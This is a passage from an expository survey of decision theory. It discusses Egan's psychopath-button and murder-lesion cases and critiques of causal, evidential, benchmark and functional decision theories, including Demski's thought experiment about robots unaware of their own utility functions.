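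Critics find this too permissive. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, takes it as obvious that refraining is the only rational choice for Paul. On Joyce's view, Paul makes no mistake if he reaches the tie and presses. Armendt answers that the critics stop deliberating at an arbitrary point. That is a fair reply to Egan's argument, but the two stopping points aren't equally bad. If Mary settles on refraining, she expects to have missed a gain of 6, and if she settles on shooting, she expects a loss of 22. Joyce suggests that loss aversion may explain the intuition. Armendt accepts that Mary will have grounds for regret either way, but doesn't count this against either act.

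It also seems to matter how she breaks the tie. If she tosses a coin, the result is no evidence about the lesion, so shooting is worth 0 to her. But if she follows her gut, and the usual correlation holds among people who do that, those who shoot will average −22. The advice to just pick allows either method.

On another version of the reply, decision theory should sometimes recommend indecision instead of an act. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, calculates that if pressing is perfectly correlated with psychopathy, Paul should be 90% inclined not to press and 10% inclined to press. Arif Ahmed objects that Paul couldn't be fairly sure of doing one thing while indifferent between that and the alternative, unless he had given up his agency. Schwarz compares Paul to someone facing two equally good stacks of hay, who can resolve to take one and be confident that he will. The comparison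 isn't very close, because the stacks remain equally good after he has chosen, but pressing looks terrible to Paul as soon as he resolves to press. Schwarz also suggests, probably more accurately, that Paul controls how inclined he is toward each act and some process below the level of reasoning then selects one.

### Why ratifiability doesn't help

One might try to rule out pressing by requiring, as Jeffrey once did, that the choice be ratifiable. If Paul is sure that he will press, pressing scores −90 and refraining 0, so pressing is not ratifiable. But if he is sure that he will refrain, pressing scores +10 and refraining 0, so refraining is not ratifiable either. A rule that permits only ratifiable choices therefore permits neither option, even though refraining seems sensible.

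Egan considers a weaker rule, lexical ratificationism, under which an agent prefers ratifiable options when there are any and otherwise chooses by expected value. This lets Paul refrain. Egan rejects the rule because of a case in which an agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how various lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars, but both would be worse off not smoking. Non-smokers are usually best off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, and the rule requires it. Yet someone who is fairly sure that she will smoke one or the other should expect not smoking to be the worst of the three.

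*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* agrees with the causalists that Egan judges CDT by a different description of the situation from the one CDT uses. But it also argues that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the agent decides on them, which is awkward because deciding on an act means forming an intention to do it.

### Does taking both boxes commit someone to pressing?

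Ahmed defends EDT, but he doesn't think Egan's cases help it. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, these cases don't either. His *Push the Button* (2012) bases the argument on the transitivity of preference, the principle that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, supposes that there is also a blue button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it costs a small fee and isn't a sign of psychopathy.

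1. If Paul can only press the blue button or do nothing, he should press it, since he is confident that he isn't a psychopath.
2. If he has to press one of the two buttons, the original one saves him the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer should press the original button.
3. If he can press either button or do nothing, a two-boxer should therefore rank the original button above the blue one, and the blue one above doing nothing.
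4. Removing the blue button shouldn't change how the other two options compare, so the two-boxer should press the original button in Egan's case.

Ahmed concludes that CDT survives Egan's objection. Noonan accepts the steps of Ahmed's argument but runs it in reverse, arguing that because pressing the button is plainly irrational, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem must be irrational too.

Schwarz rejects the third step, because Paul's beliefs depend on which options he has. When he must press one of the buttons, he can foresee that he will press the original, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and expects −90. When he can also do nothing, he ends up undecided and assigns a 10% probability to being a psychopath, so pressing the original button is worth 0. The preferences in the first two steps belong to agents with different beliefs, so transitivity doesn't apply.

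Schwarz also finds the second step odd. The psychopaths will die whichever button Paul presses, so saving the fee would be a sign of psychopathy only if psychopaths were especially likely to follow CDT.

Schwarz's reply works for causalists who let their beliefs change as they deliberate, though they have to defend ranking pressing and refraining equally. Causalists who evaluate every act by their initial beliefs can't use the reply, and Ahmed's argument seems to commit them to pressing.

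### Attempts at a better theory

Some philosophers have looked for a theory on which people should smoke but shouldn't press the button. Levinstein and Soares test functional decision theory on both of Egan's cases in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Wedgwood and Dohrn each propose a new way of scoring acts.

Wedgwood starts from Gandalf's advice to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* that people can't choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. In the same way, an agent can't choose whether she has a lesion, so she should compare her options only within each possible state of the world. Wedgwood's *benchmark theory* subtracts from each payoff the average payoff of all the options in that state, and then weights the result by evidential probabilities:

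Σ P(state | *a*) × (U(*a* in that state) − average U in that state)

In Paul's case, the average is −45 if he is a psychopath and +5 if he isn't. If pressing would prove that he is a psychopath and refraining would prove that he isn't, pressing scores −90 + 45 = −45 and refraining scores 0 − 5 = −5, so he should refrain. In the smoking lesion, smoking is 5 points above the average in every state and abstaining is 5 points below it, so the agent should smoke.

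But the average depends on options that nobody would choose. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a post by Schwarz, adds a third option for Paul that pays −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't. The averages become −100 and 0, so pressing now scores +10 and refraining 0. Adding a terrible option has therefore made it rational, according to the theory, for Paul to kill himself.

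Wedgwood anticipated this sort of problem and proposed excluding options that another option dominates, as well as those the agent is virtually certain not to choose. But Schwarz describes a choice between three options where the formula ranks a dominated option first, so it is hard to see what in the theory justifies excluding such options beforehand. He also has a simpler objection that needs no extra options. If killing the psychopaths is worth +100 instead of +10 to Paul when he isn't one, pressing scores −45 and refraining −50. Benchmark theory then recommends pressing, although Paul is certain that anyone who presses will die.

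Dohrn stays closer to EDT. He asks the agent to consider a feature that her act can't influence and check whether EDT would mislead her both if she has the feature and if she doesn't. If so, she should give the feature the same probability under every act for this decision. By default, this is the average of the feature's probabilities conditional on each act.

In a numerical version of the case of the chocolate lover with migraines, her probability of being in the pre-migraine state is 0.9 if she eats chocolate and 0.2 if she doesn't. A migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate +1. Under ordinary EDT, eating scores −89 and abstaining −20. If the probability is instead 0.55 for both acts, eating scores −54 and abstaining −55, so she eats. Dohrn uses the same probabilities for Paul and adds a small penalty for being a psychopath. With 0.55 for both acts, pressing scores −51.5 and refraining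 −5.5, because pressing would still cause his death if he were a psychopath.

Once the probabilities are equal across acts, however, this calculation is the causalist's with a different probability. Dohrn rejects Paul's original low probability because using it would favor pressing, and he allows a cautious Paul to use 0.9 instead of 0.55. Dohrn regards this flexibility as an advantage, but it means the theory gives the intuitive answer partly because the agent may choose a probability that produces it.

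### What the cases do for evidential decision theory

EDT gives the popular answer about both Mary and Paul, so causalists can no longer say that their theory matches intuition wherever it disagrees with EDT. But this doesn't make abstaining right in the smoking lesion. Mary has a causal reason not to shoot, since shooting would probably cause a disaster. The smoker has no such reason to abstain, and Egan still thinks she should smoke.

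EDT's defenders may also struggle to get both kinds of case right. If the tickle defense works for Mary, EDT and CDT use the same probability, and shooting is rational under EDT whenever that probability is below 1/4. Dohrn argues that Huw Price's defense of EDT has a similar problem, because Paul loses his evidential reason not to press if he can't treat his own free choice as a symptom of psychopathy.

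An evidentialist could reply that Mary's desire to shoot is itself evidence that she has the lesion. If noticing the desire raises her probability of having the lesion above 1/4, both theories recommend that she refrain. If it doesn't, and her desire screens off the lesion, it is much less clear that shooting would be a mistake by her own standards.

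## Functional decision theory, and agents that do not know their own motives

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent. Its defenders say the problems differ because Newcomb's predictor models how the agent makes decisions and the lesion does not.

### Predictors and lesions

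Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. The same function can run in more than one place, as when two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor's model of the agent runs the agent's procedure or something close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. The correlation between smoking and cancer is merely statistical, like two calculators both happening to be pink, and involves no such dependence.

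An FDT agent therefore intervenes on the output of her procedure, where a causalist intervenes on the act:

Σ P(outcome | do(my procedure outputs *a*)) × U(outcome)

In Newcomb's problem, her graph has arrows from the procedure to both her act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" therefore makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, so she gives each act the same score that an evidentialist does and takes one box.

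Evidentialists and causalists can turn their models of Newcomb's problem into models of the smoking lesion just by changing the labels, but an FDT agent can't, because the cancer doesn't depend on her procedure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, the lesion makes people love smoking, so there are two possible procedures, one for someone who values smoking at $1,000 and one for someone for whom it costs $1. The lesion determines which procedure controls the act and separately causes cancer. No arrow runs from either procedure to the lesion or the cancer. The agent loves smoking, but she can't tell which procedure she is running.

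Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion, and *q* the probability that the other procedure would output "smoke".

- Smoke: *p*($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refrain: *p*($10,000) + (1 − *p*)($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of survival, with survival valued at $1,000,000, and the $990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance. Changing her procedure's output changes neither *p* nor *q*, so smoking is worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking. The $1,000 is multiplied by *p* because her procedure makes a difference only if it is the one in control.

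FDT generalizes updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed. An updateless agent uses her initial beliefs to choose a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make, and then follows it.

### Egan's cases

Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that Paul shouldn't press the button that kills all psychopaths. They take a psychopath to be someone who would do certain things in certain circumstances. Paul's decision procedure determines what he would do, and therefore whether he is a psychopath. If it output "press", he would be one, and the button would kill him.

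Levinstein and Soares conclude that Mary should shoot in Murder Lesion, at least on one way of filling in the story. FDT's output follows mathematically from its inputs, so a lesion can't change it and must make people shoot in some other way. Levinstein and Soares suppose that 20% of people have the lesion and that a fraction *y* of people shoot or abstain automatically, whatever FDT recommends, with the lesion affecting which they do. Everyone else follows FDT, and 20% of them have the lesion too. For them, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and abstaining is worth 0, so an output of "shoot" adds 2 − 2*y* on average across everyone. People who shoot may still do worse than people who don't, but Levinstein and Soares attribute this to factors that FDT can't control.

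Both verdicts depend on how one draws the graph. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that Psychopath Button could have the same graph as Murder Lesion, with psychopathy partly controlling what Paul does. Under FDT, he should then press if he was confident enough at the start that he wasn't a psychopath. So FDT gives the popular answer about Paul only on a particular view of what psychopathy is.

### Supposing a different output

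The best-known technical objection to FDT is in Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which grew out of a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. To compare her options, an FDT agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. If FDT outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, then its outputting "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what else would be true in that impossible case. They assume the agent already has a graph with the answer, and they describe constructing such graphs as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

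Schwarz doubts that there is a good way to suppose that FDT recommends something it does not. In mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The agent's probabilities might become incoherent, since she would remain certain of basic arithmetic that rules out what she is supposing. It is also unclear how much else she should change. If a different output in one problem brings different outputs in others, she might choose an act because of what some other act achieves in another problem.

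Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians have no trouble reasoning about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But mathematicians usually do this before they know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who has thought the problem through is nearly certain of her own output. Schwarz wonders why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, since that is at least possible.

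The objection matters less in the smoking lesion problem, where a different output changes only whether the agent smokes. But FDT agrees with CDT there, and the objection does apply in the cases that favor FDT over CDT.

Schwarz also describes a case where FDT seems to give terrible advice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

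Anthony DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) criticizes the way people argue for FDT. DiGiovanni shares the strong intuition that one should smoke, but he doesn't think an intuition about what to do is itself a reason to do it. The reason behind this intuition seems to be that decisions aren't about managing the news. Yet he also has a strong intuition that he should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of himself, and the obvious reason, that the copy is bound to do the same, sounds like managing the news. FDT reconciles the two intuitions by identifying the agent with all copies of her decision algorithm. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human rather than an algorithm, and would need independent grounds to think otherwise.

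Yudkowsky and Soares would probably defend FDT on the grounds that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. People known to refuse blackmail rarely get blackmailed, but someone who is already being blackmailed and could escape ruin for $1 does much better by paying.

### Is the smoking lesion problem ill-posed?

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion only because of its history, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They think the usual version of the problem is unfair to evidentialists. If everyone follows EDT and believes the statistics, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion. The correlation then vanishes, and smoking is no longer bad news. For the statistics to be accurate, the evidentialist would have to live, without knowing it, among people who make decisions in some other way.

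The same charge applies to CDT. Abram Demski points out in *coherent care* (2026) that someone who knows she follows CDT expects people like her to smoke, so she must either disbelieve the statistics or think they don't apply to her. Demski calls a decision problem *calibrated* for an agent if her expectations match what would happen. He thinks a lack of calibration usually counts in favor of a decision procedure, because nobody can fault it for a mistake in a situation that will never arise.

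In June 2026 Sjölander described the sort of population in which the correlation could survive. If a person follows EDT or CDT, her theory and her beliefs completely determine whether she smokes. The lesion can therefore affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory. (Sjölander's diagram leaves out the possibility that the lesion influences which theory people adopt, as it does in Neal's story.)

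Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when one compares the average results of enforcing each theory on everyone. The proof needs two assumptions:

- Agents have correct beliefs about the averages their theory uses. Evidentialists know how well people who smoke and people who abstain actually do, and causalists know how well everyone would do if made to smoke or to abstain.
- A person's decision theory affects her results only through her act.

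Under the first assumption, everyone who follows the same theory makes the same choice, because they all compare the same two averages. Under the second, enforcing a theory has the same result as enforcing the act it recommends. CDT recommends whichever act has the best result when everyone performs it, so no theory that recommends the same act to everyone can have a better result.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory as well as to other facts about her. With the usual prizes, enforcing EDT does better than enforcing CDT if it lowers the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than 0.1 percentage points.

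The theorem is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection that the smoking lesion is ill-posed. The evidentialists in the theorem have correct beliefs about the statistics of the original, mixed population. Once everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, and those statistics are out of date.

### Robots that can't observe their own desires

Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the smoking lesion with XOR Blackmail, the letter about termites. But an evidentialist who picks a policy before any letter arrives will refuse to pay, since a policy of paying would only cost her money. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) therefore looks for a case that CDT gets right and even updateless EDT gets wrong. (To steelman an argument is to put it in its strongest form.)

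The agents are robots with one part that holds beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to score the available acts. The part that holds beliefs has no information about the utility function and can't observe the scoring. A robot therefore acts on its desires without knowing what they are, which rules out the tickle defense. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's own model of the lesion, where the agent doesn't know which of two utility functions she has.

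Half the robots love smoking and gain 10 from it. The other half lose 1 if they smoke, which is the cost of getting something to smoke. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

Suppose all the robots follow EDT, except that each occasionally acts at random and so smokes at some tiny rate ε. Robots that don't love smoking never choose to smoke, so ε is their total rate. The table shows how a smoke-lover scores its options, depending on how often smoke-lovers smoke.

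| Smoke-lovers' rate of smoking | Probability that a smoker is on the list | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.50 | −40 | −50 |
| 1.5ε | 0.60 | −50 | −50 |
| 2ε | 0.67 | −57 | −50 |
| Always | nearly 1 | −90 | nearly 0 |

Smoke-lovers would want to smoke if they smoked only at random, because smoking would then be no evidence that the hunter was coming. If they always smoked, it would be nearly conclusive evidence, and they would want to abstain. They settle at a smoking rate of 1.5ε, where smoking and abstaining score equally. At that rate, smokers have a 0.6 probability of destruction, compared with about 0.5 for abstainers. This version isn't ill-posed, because smoking and destruction remain correlated even though the robots all follow EDT and have accurate beliefs.

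The evidentialist smoke-lovers almost never smoke, although abstaining does nothing to stop the hunter. Causalist smoke-lovers smoke, and each is 10 points better off. The result is less extreme if nearly all robots love smoking. One reader of the post worked out a formula for cases where more than 90% do, and it implies that at 95%, evidentialist smoke-lovers smoke about half the time.

Updateless EDT doesn't help the robots. It works in XOR Blackmail because the agent can choose a policy as if the letter hadn't arrived, but the robots have no such observation to set aside. They already have their utility functions when they choose a policy, so choosing to smoke reveals as much about those functions then as it does later.

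Demski thinks that handing the decision to a causalist successor with access to the robot's real utility function would fail too. A robot that doesn't love smoking doesn't know this about itself, so it would worry that the successor might smoke, which it would regard as a waste. It would rather give the successor a utility function that it wrote out itself, so the choice of successor would also be evidence about the robot's desires.

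### Reversing the payoffs

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein showed that the same kind of ignorance can make CDT go wrong. In his version, the robots don't care whether the hunter destroys them. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy, which is worth +10, but a smoke-lover that smokes and survives becomes terribly sick, which brings its total to −90. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100 whether or not they survive. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

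A causalist smoke-lover thinks it has a 0.5 probability of being on the list, so it scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and declines. An evidentialist smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list and won't live to get sick. It therefore scores smoking at about +10 and smokes, which is the correct choice.

Another reader defended CDT with a structurally similar story. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. If a good person can't tell which kind she is and lives among mostly evil people, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. But if evil people never have a reason to take the sword, then anyone who deliberately takes it is good, and the causalist ignores this evidence.

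Treutlein traces both problems to an inconsistency in how the robots calculate. They are uncertain which utility function they have when they assign probabilities, but they use their actual utility function to value every outcome. He suggests valuing each possibility with the utility function the robot would have if that possibility were true. All robots then get the same scores and make the same choice, so the choice is no evidence of which utility function a robot has. With Demski's payoffs, smoking would score 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke. This method is consistent, but it makes the half that don't enjoy smoking lose utility by doing it, and with Treutlein's own payoffs it makes smoke-lovers abstain.

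### Learning from one's own choice

Treutlein's case nearly persuaded Demski to give up on CDT, but later in 2017 he moved partway back toward it. He pointed out that CDT and EDT can differ only if the agent fails to observe some direct cause of her decision, since otherwise CDT has no correlation to remove. This argument generalizes the tickle defense, but it does not settle how often decisions have such unobserved causes or whether CDT handles them correctly.

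Demski thinks it sometimes doesn't. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team is his favorite. When he buys a team's merchandise on impulse, he nearly always picks the right team, and he would hate to own anything from the wrong one. Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth +10 to him and a wrong one −10, and his impulse is right 95% of the time. An evidentialist values buying a mug at 9.5 − 0.5 = +9 and buys one. A causalist gives each mug a 0.25 probability of being right, regardless of which one he picks, so he values every mug at −5 and doesn't buy one.

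The fan is supposed to be following EDT or CDT, so his choice of the right mug needs an explanation. Demski stipulates that the fan's decision procedure adds a tiny bonus to the score of anything from the right team, which is enough to break ties. An evidentialist fan then reliably buys the right mug.

Demski's diagnosis is that EDT confuses evidence with influence, while CDT throws away the evidence along with the influence. He proposed a rule that keeps them apart. An act *a* is acceptable only if, for every available act *b*,

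E(U | the agent chose *a*, do(*a*)) ≥ E(U | the agent chose *a*, do(*b*))

where E(U | ...) is expected utility. In other words, the act must still be the best intervention after the agent learns that she has chosen it. The idea is close to Jeffrey's ratifiability.

In the original robot case, smoking is worth 10 more points to a smoke-lover whichever choice it learns it has made, so only smoking is acceptable. With Treutlein's payoffs, abstaining is acceptable too, because a robot that learns it has abstained still doesn't know whether it is on the list. For the football fan, every mug is acceptable, and so is buying nothing. The rule allows the sensible act in all three cases, but when it also allows others, it gives no way to choose among them. Demski later noticed that the rule may also allow no act at all, as in Paul's case.

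Demski is fairly doubtful that real artificial agents would have the kind of self-ignorance that makes CDT useful. In 2017 he called the robots a bad design, though not an unrealistic extrapolation of AI systems at the time, and a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. As a more natural example, he considered a cosmic ray that hits a computer and changes its decision. But the remedy for that is to run the calculation more than once, and CDT could make things worse by stopping the agent from inferring from a strange choice that something has gone wrong. A more promising example, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, is an agent that treats its choice as evidence about whether its own logic is consistent. Demski wasn't sure that this could happen to a well-built agent.

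By 2026, in *coherent care*, he was putting more weight on learning. He thinks that even agents that can't inspect their beliefs, desires or decision procedure should learn about their own behavior over time, and that this is enough for the tickle defense. The robots might learn enough if the hunter were slow. With ε at 1%, a smoke-lover would smoke about 15 times in every thousand choices and the others about 10 times, so a robot with a long enough record could work out which kind it was. Smoking again would then give it no new evidence about its kind, so an evidentialist smoke-lover could smoke.
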